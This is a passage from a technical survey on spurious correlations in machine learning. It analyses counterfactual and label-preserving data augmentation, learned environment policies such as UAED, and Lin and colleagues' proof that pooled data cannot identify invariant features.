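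Generated images can introduce a new shortcut. If they make up a larger share of one class than another, the generator's visual traces predict the label. For this reason, an earlier method that Luo and colleagues describe doesn't mix real and generated images. It trains first on balanced generated images and then fine-tunes on real ones.

### Edits that flip the label

In language tasks, people have often made counterfactuals by hand, changing as few words as possible to make the original label wrong. For example, the sentence "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" entails that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the entailed sentence makes the pair a contradiction. Everything the editor leaves unchanged now appears with both labels, so the network should learn to ignore it.

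The trouble is that the editor also leaves alone words that matter. Changing "two" to "three" would have made a contradiction too. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show the consequences in a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x_r = yμ_r + noise (invariant)
x_s = yμ_s + noise (spurious),

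where the noise has variance 1 in every direction and μ_r and μ_s have length 1. Least-squares regression on unedited data gives the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, so it relies equally on both. A regression on the invariant features alone gives μ_r/2.

A complete edit moves all the invariant features to the other class, from x_r to x_r − 2yμ_r, and flips the label. Every value of x_s then occurs once with each label. The weight on x_s therefore drops to zero, and the regression recovers μ_r/2, as intended.

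Now suppose the editor changes only some of the invariant features, with mean yμ₁, and let a = ‖μ₁‖² be their share of the invariant signal. The other invariant features also occur once with each label, so their weight drops to zero too. The regression keeps only the edited features, with weight μ₁/(1 + a). On test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's output is

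- **without edits:** 1/6
- **with partial edits:** (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

Partial edits are therefore worse than none if a is below 1/2. (Joshi and He state the threshold as about 0.767, but solving the regression from their definitions gives 1/2. At a = 0.6, for example, the error is 0.125 with edits and 0.167 without.)

Their experiments on language inference show the same effect. They sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 1,400 examples at a time. The columns give accuracy (%) on test examples made with each type of edit.

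| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number word changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on examples of that type and lowered it on the other three. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit that Joshi and He tested.

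With the number of language inference examples fixed, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, a dataset none of the models had trained on. Collecting more edits did not help in the same way. Edited data beat unedited data only below about 2,000 examples, perhaps because editors kept making the same kinds of change. Edited data also raised the MNLI accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered that of RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

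Human editors can also strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and after editing, contradictions made up an even larger share of the sentences with negation words. Accuracy on MNLI examples where a negation word is misleading fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Machines can make such edits more cheaply, but they may reproduce the same patterns. *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to write a new second sentence for each possible label, given the first sentence. This improved accuracy on a difficult test set by a relative 2.9%. However, the model learns from sentences that people wrote for each label, so if people tended to use negation to write contradictions, the model will tend to do so too.

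### Rewriting text and keeping the label

Edits that keep the label leave the invariant features and their relation to the label intact, so Joshi and He's objection does not apply to them. Suppose an editor randomises some of the spurious features in the linear model and misses the rest, which carry a share m of the spurious signal. The error is then m / (2(2 + m)). It falls steadily from 1/6 when the editor randomises none of the spurious features to zero when it randomises all of them, so even an incomplete edit helps. The calculation assumes that the edit damages no invariant features.

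Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, apply the idea to hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style predicts the diagnosis. Another hospital has different caregivers, and the correlation breaks. Their remedy is to estimate what each of the K caregivers would have written about each of the N patients, and to minimise the average loss over all of these versions:

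(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ).

Here x̂ᵢ(c) is caregiver c's estimated note about patient i, and the diagnosis yᵢ stays the same.

For the hospital notes, they work with numerical representations of the text. They find a similar patient j whose discharge summary caregiver c did write, measure how that summary differs from j's earlier note, and add the difference to patient i's earlier note:

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ − xⱼ,earlier).

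This assumes that caregiver c would change the notes of similar patients in the same way. When tested on identifying medical conditions in another hospital's notes, the method raised precision by more than seven points and recall by more than eight. It also performed better than IRM, GroupDRO and reweighting.

For restaurant reviews, the task was to predict the overall rating, and the training data was sampled so that mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. A language model rewrote each review in the style of matched examples.

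| Training method | Accuracy without the added correlation (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 84 | 68 |
| Extra reviews from a language model, without matching | 80 | 62 |
| Rewriting with matched examples | 84 | 75 |

The unmatched reviews made results worse in both settings, so the benefit came from how Feder and colleagues guided the language model, not from the extra text.

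Reweighting can also remove the correlation, by giving each sample the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), where c is now the spurious attribute. With unlimited data, reweighting leads to the same classifier. With limited data, it depends heavily on a few samples. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land would get a weight of 14.7, so together they would count as much as 825 unweighted images. The 4,795 weighted images have an effective sample size of about 1,190, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw².

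Feder and colleagues express this in two bounds on the error. The bound for reweighting gets worse as the attribute and the label depend more strongly on each other. The bound for counterfactual augmentation does not include this dependence, but it adds a penalty for the distance between the generated samples and the true counterfactuals. The better method therefore depends on how small the rare groups are and how accurate the generated samples are.

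In a simulation, they made the edits incomplete, moving the spurious features on average only a fifth of the way to their new values. Editing still beat reweighting when the spurious correlation was strong. This matches the calculation for the linear model, though the simulated edits never changed the invariant features.

Feder and colleagues' approach solves the problem of rare combinations, but both methods still need someone to identify and label the spurious attribute (here, the caregiver's identity or whether a review mentions food).

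### When the edit changes the wrong thing

Ilse and colleagues concede that they usually cannot check their condition in practice. An edit may miss some spurious features or change features that the network needs. They tested this risk by applying all ten candidate edits at once instead of a selected few.

| Dataset | Selected edits (%) | All ten edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 95.9 | 70.5 |
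| Colored MNIST | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 74.9 | 58.8 |

On PACS, the 58.8% is worse than the 67.1% for ordinary training, and rotation alone lowered accuracy considerably. An edit can keep the label correct and still remove useful information. A person turned upside down is still a person, but people and animals are usually upright, which helps a network recognise them.

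Changing the samples can help even if it also alters some invariant features. In a simulation with five spurious and five invariant features, Ilse and colleagues added noise to different numbers of each. Adding noise to at least three spurious features gave a lower error than ordinary training, even when some invariant features were noisy too.

Language models can do subtler harm. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who always records blood pressure, perhaps because most of the caregiver's patients have high blood pressure. A model asked to imitate the caregiver's style might invent a high reading for a patient who never had one. To prevent this, they also give the model the patient's actual measurements. This works if, among patients with the same measurements, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written.

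Another approach uses the model to identify the spurious part of each sample, then swaps that part between samples. Yadav and colleagues describe one such method for images, Decompose-and-Compose. It uses an ERM network's attribution scores (estimates of how much each region affects the output) to separate causal from non-causal regions, then recombines regions from different images. In their comparison, it scored 92.4% on Waterbirds, with group labels used for validation.

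Graph learning uses a similar idea for data such as networks of co-authors, where people change jobs and collaborations shift. In *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2025) infer hidden environments from how the network changes over time. For each person in the network, their model separates patterns that seem stable from those that seem to depend on the environment. It then replaces the environment-dependent patterns with samples from past or predicted environments, and is trained to keep its predictions the same.

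*Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) changes the network's representations of existing samples instead of producing new samples. If the representation of a dog in water resembles those of the "drake" class, the method shifts it further towards the average drake representation and keeps the label "dog". A formula gives an approximate upper bound on the average loss over infinitely many such shifts, so the method adds little computation. However, the average drake representation includes the duck as well as the water, so the shift changes more than the background.

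Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification*, create text environments by replacing synonyms, restructuring sentences and altering features that a causal graph marks as irrelevant. However, they fit the graph to a mixture of how often labels occur together and how similar their meanings are. Neither measure distinguishes a cause from a correlation, so the graph may not separate causal features from spurious ones.

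If the model confuses the spurious features with the real ones, swapping makes a network rely more on the shortcut. Suppose the model treats shape as the spurious part of Colored MNIST. Swapping shapes between images while keeping their colours and labels makes shape useless for predicting the label, while colour still agrees with 85% of the labels. A network trained on the swapped images would learn to rely on colour alone.

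## Learning which changes to make

For most of the edits described so far, a person first decided that the background, the hue or the caregiver's style should not matter. An algorithm can make part of this decision by selecting edits from a list or learning how often and how strongly to apply them.

### Selecting edits that hide the environment

Ilse and colleagues choose among their ten candidate edits with a three-step rule based on their causal graph. If an edit simulates an intervention on the features that the environment produces, it should be hard to tell which environment the edited image came from.

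1. Divide the samples from the training environments into a training part and a validation part.
2. For each candidate edit, train a classifier to predict an image's environment, applying the edit to the training images. Record its validation accuracy.
3. Select the edit with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, plus any others within its standard error.

Rotated MNIST has three training angles, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 64.7% with random rotation and at least 88.8% with each of the other nine edits, so rotation is the clear choice. The rule can also set the strength of an edit. In one test, accuracy was 92.6% with rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and 51.7% with rotations over the full circle.

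The rule is much less decisive on the other two datasets. On PACS, accuracy was between 96.0% and 97.0% for all ten edits. The rule selected the four colour edits and rejected the horizontal flip by less than 0.1 percentage points. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.4%, about the same as guessing. The two environments differ in how often colour agrees with the label, but the classifier is not given the label, and red and green are about equally common in both. The classifier can tell the environments apart only by how often colour agrees with shape (65% in one and 70% in the other), so even the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. The rule correctly chose hue over rotation, but by only about 0.002 percentage points.

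The rule still needs environment labels, because the classifier has to learn to predict them. The rule also ignores the class label, so an edit that blanked out the whole image would score best. Ilse and colleagues prevent this by manually limiting the strength of each edit.

### A learned distribution over changes

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) presents UAED, a method that learns a probability distribution over changes while it trains the network. UAED does not use the environment classifier.

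Let γ stand for a particular change, such as an angle of rotation or the share of digits to colour against their label. Applying this change to the training data generates an environment in which a network with weights θ has average loss R_γ(θ). The policy Π gives the probability of each γ. UAED solves

minimise over θ and Π: E[R_γ(θ)] + η P(θ, Π) + β KL(Π ‖ Π₀),

where the expectation is over changes drawn from Π. The first term is the average loss across the generated environments. P is a robustness penalty, which depends on the chosen method. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the policy close to a fixed starting distribution Π₀, called the prior. The constants η and β set the weights of the two extra terms.

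Adaptive IRM uses the gradient penalty from IRMv1, averaged over the policy:

P = E ‖∇w R_γ(w·f)‖², evaluating the gradient at w = 1.

Adaptive risk extrapolation uses the variance of R_γ instead. Another version uses CORAL, an existing method that penalises differences between environments in the covariances of the network's features. Adaptive GroupDRO replaces the average loss and the penalty with a smooth approximation to the worst loss:

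(1/λ) log E[exp(λ R_γ(θ))] + β KL(Π ‖ Π₀).

The exponential gives environments with high loss more influence over the network's updates, and a larger λ strengthens this effect.

For a change measured by a number between 0 and 1, the policy is a Beta distribution, and a small neural network sets its two parameters. For a choice among categories, the policy is a list of probabilities. At each training step, UAED draws a batch of data and a few values of γ (five on the digit datasets and three on Waterbirds). It updates the policy while holding the main network fixed, then does the reverse. Matymov and colleagues prove that these alternating updates approach a stationary point under standard smoothness conditions, but a stationary point need not be a good solution.

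### What the guarantee covers

UAED comes with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that limits the loss on new data in terms of the training loss and the complexity of what the algorithm has learned. It applies to any test mix of environments whose KL divergence from the learned policy is at most ρ. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on such a mix is, with high probability, no more than the sum of three quantities:

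- the average training loss under the learned policy
- a term that grows with the complexity of the network and policy and shrinks with the number of samples
- √(ρ/2), which allows for the difference between the test mix and the policy.

The bound therefore covers test environments close to those the policy already generates, and even then it can be very loose. Suppose the policy gives five rotations equal probability and the test uses only one of them. The divergence is ln 5, or 1.61, so the third term alone is 0.90, when the worst possible loss is 1. Colored MNIST's test set has a single fixed rate of colour agreement. Its divergence from any Beta distribution is infinite, so the bound does not apply to it.

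The bound also holds for any robustness penalty, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another, or to use one at all. Matymov and colleagues say the connection between their guarantee and worst-case performance outside the training distribution remains an open question.

### Results on digits

On Colored MNIST, adaptive IRM reached 72.3% accuracy when the colours were reversed. IRM reached 66.8% with the usual two environments, in which colour contradicts the label for 10% and 20% of digits. It reached 72.2% with better-chosen environments, where the rates were 20% and 80%. UAED thus matched a good manual choice without anyone having to pick the two rates. (In the same paper's test of how many values of γ to draw, the default setting scored 71.4%, so the gain over ordinary IRM may be nearer 4.6 points than 5.5.)

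However, UAED can recolour digits, whereas IRM on the usual environments cannot. The final policy coloured 35.4% of digits against their label on average, so colour agreed with the label 64.6% of the time. Shape is a better predictor, at 75%, so an ideal ERM network trained on that mix would reach the 75% ceiling without any invariance penalty. The same is true of the manual choice, because its rates of 20% and 80% average 50%, which makes colour uninformative. Both results may therefore be due more to the recolouring than to IRM.

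Two simpler methods that use the same knowledge, random hue changes with small shifts and ERM on greyscale images, scored slightly higher.

The rotated MNIST experiment has a similar problem. Matymov and colleagues tested a two-class version, with digits below 5 in one class and the rest in the other, at five angles from 0 to 180 degrees. Worst-case accuracy was 94.2% for adaptive IRM and 65.8% for IRM. But IRM trained only on 0 and 90 degrees, while the adaptive policy could use all five test angles and settled on roughly equal probabilities for them. Choosing among those angles at random would give about the same distribution without learning a policy. Without a comparison to ERM trained with random rotations, the experiment doesn't show whether learning the policy helped.

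### Results on Waterbirds

With a ResNet50, adaptive GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for GroupDRO. The 86.0% figure comes from earlier work, but Sagawa et al. and Yadav et al. both report more than 91% for GroupDRO.

The ResNet18 results are a better test because Matymov and colleagues report both the fixed and the adaptive version of each method.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, fixed environments (%) | Worst-group accuracy, adaptive (%) |
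|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Risk extrapolation | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| CORAL | 73.0 | 75.0 |

Removing the adaptive policy from GroupDRO left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 78.0% and lowered average accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.0%. Keeping the policy but removing the KL term lowered worst-group accuracy to 75.2%, which is worse than using no policy. The other two methods gained from the policy, but the Waterbirds results have no error bars.

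Matymov and colleagues also ran the adaptive methods on PACS, where adaptive GroupDRO averaged 85.3%. They give no baselines for that dataset, so the figure does not show whether adapting the environments helped.

### Whether the policy is adversarial

Matymov and colleagues minimise their objective over both the policy and the network, and their convergence proof does the same. EIIL, by contrast, chooses environments that maximise the same IRM penalty. Matymov and colleagues nevertheless describe their policy as seeking out difficult environments. They write that adaptive IRM concentrates on a correlation that maximises the penalty, and that the policy moves towards worst cases late in training.

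A policy that minimises the loss makes easy environments more likely. Suppose two environments have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and λ is 5. With equal probabilities, the main term of the adaptive GroupDRO objective is 0.67. If the policy raises the probability of the easier environment to 90%, the term falls to 0.41, although the network has not improved in either environment. Adaptive GroupDRO is still partly adversarial because, for any given policy, it trains the network mainly on the harder environments, but the policy can make those environments rarer.

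The penalties have the same weakness. If a policy always generates the same environment, the loss doesn't vary across environments, so the risk extrapolation penalty is zero whatever the network has learned. In the paper, the variance of the loss was about 100 times lower for adaptive IRM than for IRM. This could be because the network became more invariant, or because the policy generated more similar environments.

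The ablations on Colored MNIST fit a minimising policy.

| Version of adaptive IRM | Digits coloured against their label (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.4 | 72.3 |
| Fixed variance for the policy | 31.2 | 69.5 |
| No network to set the policy's parameters | 28.7 | 68.9 |
| No KL term | 19.8 | 67.5 |

A network that relies on colour has a lower loss when fewer digits have colours that contradict their labels. Without the KL term, the policy coloured fewer digits this way, whereas an adversary would have coloured more, and test accuracy fell. The useful environments therefore seem to come largely from the prior, which someone has to choose, and the KL term stops the policy from moving too far from it.

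Other methods do search for the worst case. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) deals with images to which their owners have added small perturbations so that networks learn the perturbations instead of the content. The framework trains a policy by gradient ascent to raise the loss of a surrogate model, on the theory that a change that greatly raises the loss has probably disrupted the shortcut. Another method worked better on two kinds of perturbation, which the paper attributes to the policy specialising in the shortcut its surrogate had learned. EIIL depends on its reference model in a similar way.

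*Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training a network, as UAED does, but with the opposite aim. Its policy selects changes to each image that make detection harder, then stays fixed while the detector trains on the changed images.

A worst-case search can destroy the object in an image, because doing so also raises the loss. For example, the most damaging edit to a bird photograph is to remove the bird. The garlic method therefore requires changes to preserve the structure of the image. An adversarial version of UAED would need a similar limit.

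### The family of changes

UAED learns the probabilities of the changes, but not the changes themselves, so the claim by Matymov and colleagues that it works "without predefined groups or manual environment design" is true only of the probabilities. On Colored MNIST, the policy can vary only how often colour agrees with the label, and on Rotated MNIST only the angle. On Waterbirds, it varies either the strength of the link between bird and background or the mix of the four groups. In each case, someone has already identified the feature that misleads the network. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that users must specify the family of changes, and suggest learning it as future work.

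The Waterbirds experiments also use group information directly. Choosing among the four groups requires knowing which group each training image belongs to, and worst-group validation accuracy determined when to stop training.

A better policy would not help if the family of changes were wrong. If UAED could only rotate the digits in Colored MNIST, colour would agree with the label equally often at every angle, so colour would look invariant under any policy. *SplitJEPA* (2026), which learns from pairs of observations, describes the same problem for combinations of features. If a robot's camera angle and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and a learner cannot distinguish it from invariant content. A family of changes therefore needs to vary every spurious feature separately.

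### Finding the factor automatically

Many newer methods still start with a fixed set of changes. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) generates its environments with predetermined sequences of texture, lighting and geometric changes. AutoBackSwap learns to separate birds from backgrounds, but Roder and Schweighofer chose in advance to replace the background.

Another way to look for the factor is to use pretrained models. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park et al., 2026) uses a model trained on images and text to list keywords for each training image. Among the keywords that make a class more likely, excluding the class name, it selects the one that carries the most information about the class. On Waterbirds, it selected "water" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds. An image editor then produces counterexamples by changing either the selected attribute or the class.

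The method was tested on training data with no counterexamples. On a version of Colored MNIST, accuracy on digits with a misleading colour rose from 0.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, with a ResNet18 trained from scratch, accuracy on mismatched birds rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, while accuracy on matching birds fell from 95.1% to 91.5%. Editing the original images gave an average accuracy of 74.9% across matching and mismatched birds, compared with 62.0% for generating new images from edited captions, probably because captions leave out details such as pose.

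The selection rule selects the attribute that best predicts the class, but invariant features predict the class too. If the keywords for most waterbirds included "webbed feet", the method could select that attribute and edit the feet. The method works on Waterbirds because the model's keywords describe the scenery more consistently than the anatomy.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text and also checks whether the network uses them. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short expression that is true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each pattern out of sample texts while preserving their meaning, and the method measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

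On MNLI, this check confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so one network can rely on a correlation that another does not. The confirmed patterns also define groups for retraining the network's last layer. On CivilComments, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups.

The edits show that the classifier depends on a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious. UNMASK relies mainly on a language model for that judgement, prompting it for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. The method therefore uses a language model's knowledge of the task in place of a human's.

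### Learning the change itself

In 2021, Ilse and colleagues knew of no method that could learn from purely observational data which changes leave a problem essentially the same. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns such changes for an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards. It fits smooth transformations of the agent's states and actions, penalising those that change the rewards or the way states evolve. It then adds transformed copies of the agent's experience to the training data.

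An image classifier has less information for learning which changes to make. The closest equivalent would be to learn the changes that preserve the relation between image and label in the pooled data. In Waterbirds, moving a bird from water to land makes the label "waterbird" much less likely under that relation, so the method would reject the change needed to remove the spurious correlation.

For graphs that change over time, *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) infers a continuous distribution over hidden environments and draws many samples from it to simulate interventions. Nobody has to name the spurious factor, but the method builds this distribution from the parts of the graph it has classified as variable, so errors in that classification would carry over to the generated environments.

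Lopez-Paz writes that people still mostly choose the environments, and sketches how a language model could choose them instead. Given a question, the model would propose perspectives or irrelevant factors that might change the answer, respond under each one, and keep what the responses have in common. No experiments have tested this proposal yet. Lopez-Paz also points out that contexts generated by one model are not independent sources, so comparing them cannot expose an error present throughout the model's training data.

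## Why pooled data cannot reveal which features are invariant

Every method for inferring environments has relied on some hint about which feature is spurious. Lin and colleagues proved that neither a better algorithm nor a larger dataset can make the hint unnecessary. Two causal processes can produce exactly the same pooled data even when the feature that is invariant in one is spurious in the other, so an algorithm that receives only inputs and labels must be wrong about at least one of them.

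### One distribution, two causal explanations

Their example uses the proportions of Colored MNIST. Shape, colour and label each take the value 0 or 1, and the two labels are equally common. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, independently of each other once the label is known. The probability that both agree with the label is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, that only shape does is 0.1125, that only colour does is 0.2125, and that neither does is 0.0375, as in the earlier table for EIIL.

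These numbers come from how Colored MNIST generates its data: the shape influences the label, and the label influences the colour. Only colour's agreement with the label changes between environments (80% in one and 90% in the other), so shape is the invariant feature.

Lin and colleagues built a counterpart, MCOLOR, that starts from the colour. The label copies the colour with probability 0.85. The shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.75. Colour is the invariant feature in MCOLOR, yet the four probabilities are the same as in the other dataset.

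With environment labels, the spurious feature is easy to identify because its agreement with the label changes between environments. Pooling hides this change and leaves only each feature's average agreement. Collecting more pooled data does not help, because the two processes produce exactly the same pooled distribution.

Relying on the spurious feature greatly reduces accuracy at test time, when that feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. On Colored MNIST, a rule that follows shape is right 75% of the time, while one that follows colour is right 10% of the time. On MCOLOR, the shape rule is right 10% of the time and the colour rule 85%.

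### The general theorem

Theorem 1 extends the example to almost any pooled dataset. Its premises are mild:

- The invariant features X_v are the direct causes of the label, so Y = g(X_v, ε), where the noise ε is independent of X_v.
- The input is X = q(X_v, X_s), where X_s are the spurious features and different combinations of features never give the same input.
- The data mix several environments, and P(X_s, Y) is not zero.

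Under these premises, another set of features X′_v, which includes at least one of the original spurious features, could equally well be the invariant set. Together with the remaining features and some noise, it generates the same distribution P(X, Y).

The proof reorders the causal story. By the chain rule of probability,

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s).

We can sample from the right-hand side by drawing the spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, then the old invariant feature given both. Each step needs only an equation and an independent random number, so the steps define a causal model. If there are several invariant features, swapping one of them is enough.

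Lin and colleagues' proof constructs the alternative causal model but not its environments. We can add two environments by splitting the samples on η, the random number, uniform between 0 and 1, that sets the old invariant feature in the last step. Samples with η below 1/2 go in one environment and the rest in the other. The spurious feature has the same relation to the label in both environments, because η played no part in that relation, while the old invariant feature's relation to the label generally changes.

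The two stories are not equally believable, because standing in a forest does not turn a gull into a landbird. But this knowledge comes from outside the dataset, and the theorem applies only to algorithms that use the dataset alone. Lin and colleagues compare the result to similar limits in causal discovery and in learning disentangled representations, where several explanations also fit the data until someone adds an assumption.

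### The same methods on both datasets

Lin and colleagues trained several methods on Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. The table gives their accuracy (%). The last row is for ERM trained on the invariant feature alone.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
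| EIIL | No | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| ERM, invariant feature only | No | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The three methods without environment labels had almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected if each method learned the same rule on both. IRM's training accuracy differed by 13.5 points between the datasets because the environment labels led it to rely on shape in one and colour in the other.

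The test accuracies also fit a single rule per method. Suppose a network predicts the label that shape and colour indicate when they agree, and follows shape in a fraction p of the cases where they conflict. Its expected test accuracy is

- **Colored MNIST:** 0.10 + 0.65p
- **MCOLOR:** 0.85 − 0.75p.

EIIL's 67.2% on Colored MNIST implies that p is 0.88, which predicts 19% on MCOLOR, close to the actual 17.8%. The same calculation predicts MCOLOR accuracies of 80% for ERM and 72% for Learning from Failure. Each point that such a method gains on Colored MNIST therefore lowers its MCOLOR accuracy by about 1.15 points. IRM does well on both only because it has the environment labels.

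### When the easy feature is the right one

In these two datasets, colour is both easier to learn and the stronger predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues separated ease of learning from predictive strength by adding a mirrored pair of datasets in which shape is the stronger predictor. They compared ERM with GroupDRO trained on XRM's environments, which come from confident mistakes on held-out data.

| Dataset | Invariant feature | Stronger predictor | ERM | XRM | Best possible |
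|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape | Colour | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Inverse Colored MNIST | Shape | Shape | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Inverse MCOLOR | Colour | Shape | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | Colour | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

XRM outperformed ERM whenever the invariant feature was the harder one to learn and did worse whenever it was the easier one, regardless of which feature better predicted the label.

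The exact figures are puzzling, though, because Colored MNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled training data, so ERM should learn the same network on both. A network that scores 85% on MCOLOR must almost always predict according to colour, so it would score about 10% on Colored MNIST, not 37%. An XRM score of 71% on Colored MNIST implies about 15% on MCOLOR, not 57%. Something besides the pooled data, perhaps the choice of settings, must have differed between the runs. The results agree in direction with Lin and colleagues' experiment, but the size of the gaps is uncertain.

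### What each method assumes

Since the data cannot identify the spurious feature, each method has a built-in rule for choosing it.

| Method | What it treats as spurious |
|---|---|
| EIIL | Whatever the reference model relies on |
| HRM | The features whose relation to the label differs most between clusters |
| Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice | Whatever a deliberately limited first model learns |
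| XRM | Whatever the twin networks learn fastest |

Apart from HRM's, these rules amount to much the same assumption, that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one.

The assumption that the easiest feature is spurious is reasonable for lake backgrounds, coloured patches on skin photographs and the blue skies behind planes in CIFAR-10, but wrong for a network that must distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, where colour is both the easiest feature and the correct one. Similarly, the word "disgusting" is an easy and valid cue in restaurant reviews. If a method split these reviews by the first model's errors, the error group would mostly contain mislabelled or sarcastic reviews, and the method would then train the final network to stop relying on the word.

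Lin and colleagues' three real datasets give a fairer test than hand-picked examples. The first contains house prices, with houses built between 1900 and 1950 for training and later ones for testing. The second contains CelebA photographs, sampled so that gender is a misleading cue for predicting whether a person is smiling. The third contains satellite measurements for classifying land cover, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa.

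| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, worst-case squared error (lower is better) | 0.670 | 1.391 | – |
| Smiling, worst-case accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 50.5 | 44.4 |
| Land cover, accuracy in Africa (%) | 58.3 | 64.8 | 61.7 |

The assumption seems to hold for land cover and makes little difference for smiling, but it is harmful for house prices, where EIIL's training error was six times ERM's (0.684 against 0.114). This suggests that EIIL discarded features that matter. The size of a house, for example, is presumably easy to learn from but also actually affects its price.

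Pezeshki and colleagues accept that nobody could tell from the training data alone whether to apply ERM or XRM to their mirrored pair. In practice, there is often evidence from outside the pooled data. People usually try these methods after an ordinary network has failed in a new setting, and that failure is a good reason to distrust whatever the network learned first.

### Auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues address this problem with ZIN, which infers environments from an auxiliary variable Z that accompanies each sample, such as time, location or other metadata. Z does not have to be an environment label, but it must contain some information about the environments.

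A small network ρ reads Z and gives each sample a probability of belonging to each of K environments. ZIN then solves

min over Φ, ω; max over ρ, ω₁, …, ω_K: R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ].

R is the average loss of a shared classifier ω on the representation Φ. Rₖ is environment k's part of that loss, with each sample weighted by its probability of belonging there. ωₖ is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. If ωₖ has a lower loss in that environment than ω, the bracket is positive, and the representation must contain something whose relation to the label changes between environments. Training adjusts the partition ρ to maximize this penalty and the representation Φ to reduce it.

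EIIL also searches for the most damaging split, but it can assign each sample to any environment, while ZIN has to treat samples with the same Z alike. Suppose Z is the time of day, and the link between colour and label is stronger in the afternoon. ZIN can separate morning from afternoon, which reveals that the link varies. But it cannot gather the images whose shape is misleading into one environment, because they occur equally often at all hours.

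#### Necessary and sufficient conditions

ZIN's guarantee rests on two conditions, which EDNIL later borrowed for its own inferred environments:

- **Invariance preserving:** H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every partition ρ. No way of dividing the data by Z may make the invariant features look unstable.
- **Non-invariance distinguishing:** for each spurious feature X_s, some partition satisfies H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is positive. At least one division by Z must expose each spurious feature.

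Lin and colleagues prove that if the invariance-preserving and distinguishing conditions hold, the objective selects exactly the invariant features for a suitable range of λ. The proof assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature adds some new information, and that adding features cannot cancel a spurious feature's penalty. Both conditions are also necessary. If the invariance-preserving condition fails, ZIN selects a different set of features. If the distinguishing condition fails, a spurious feature adds predictive power without incurring a penalty, so ZIN keeps it. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and, under stronger assumptions, linear representations. They do not cover deep networks, which Lin and colleagues use in their experiments.

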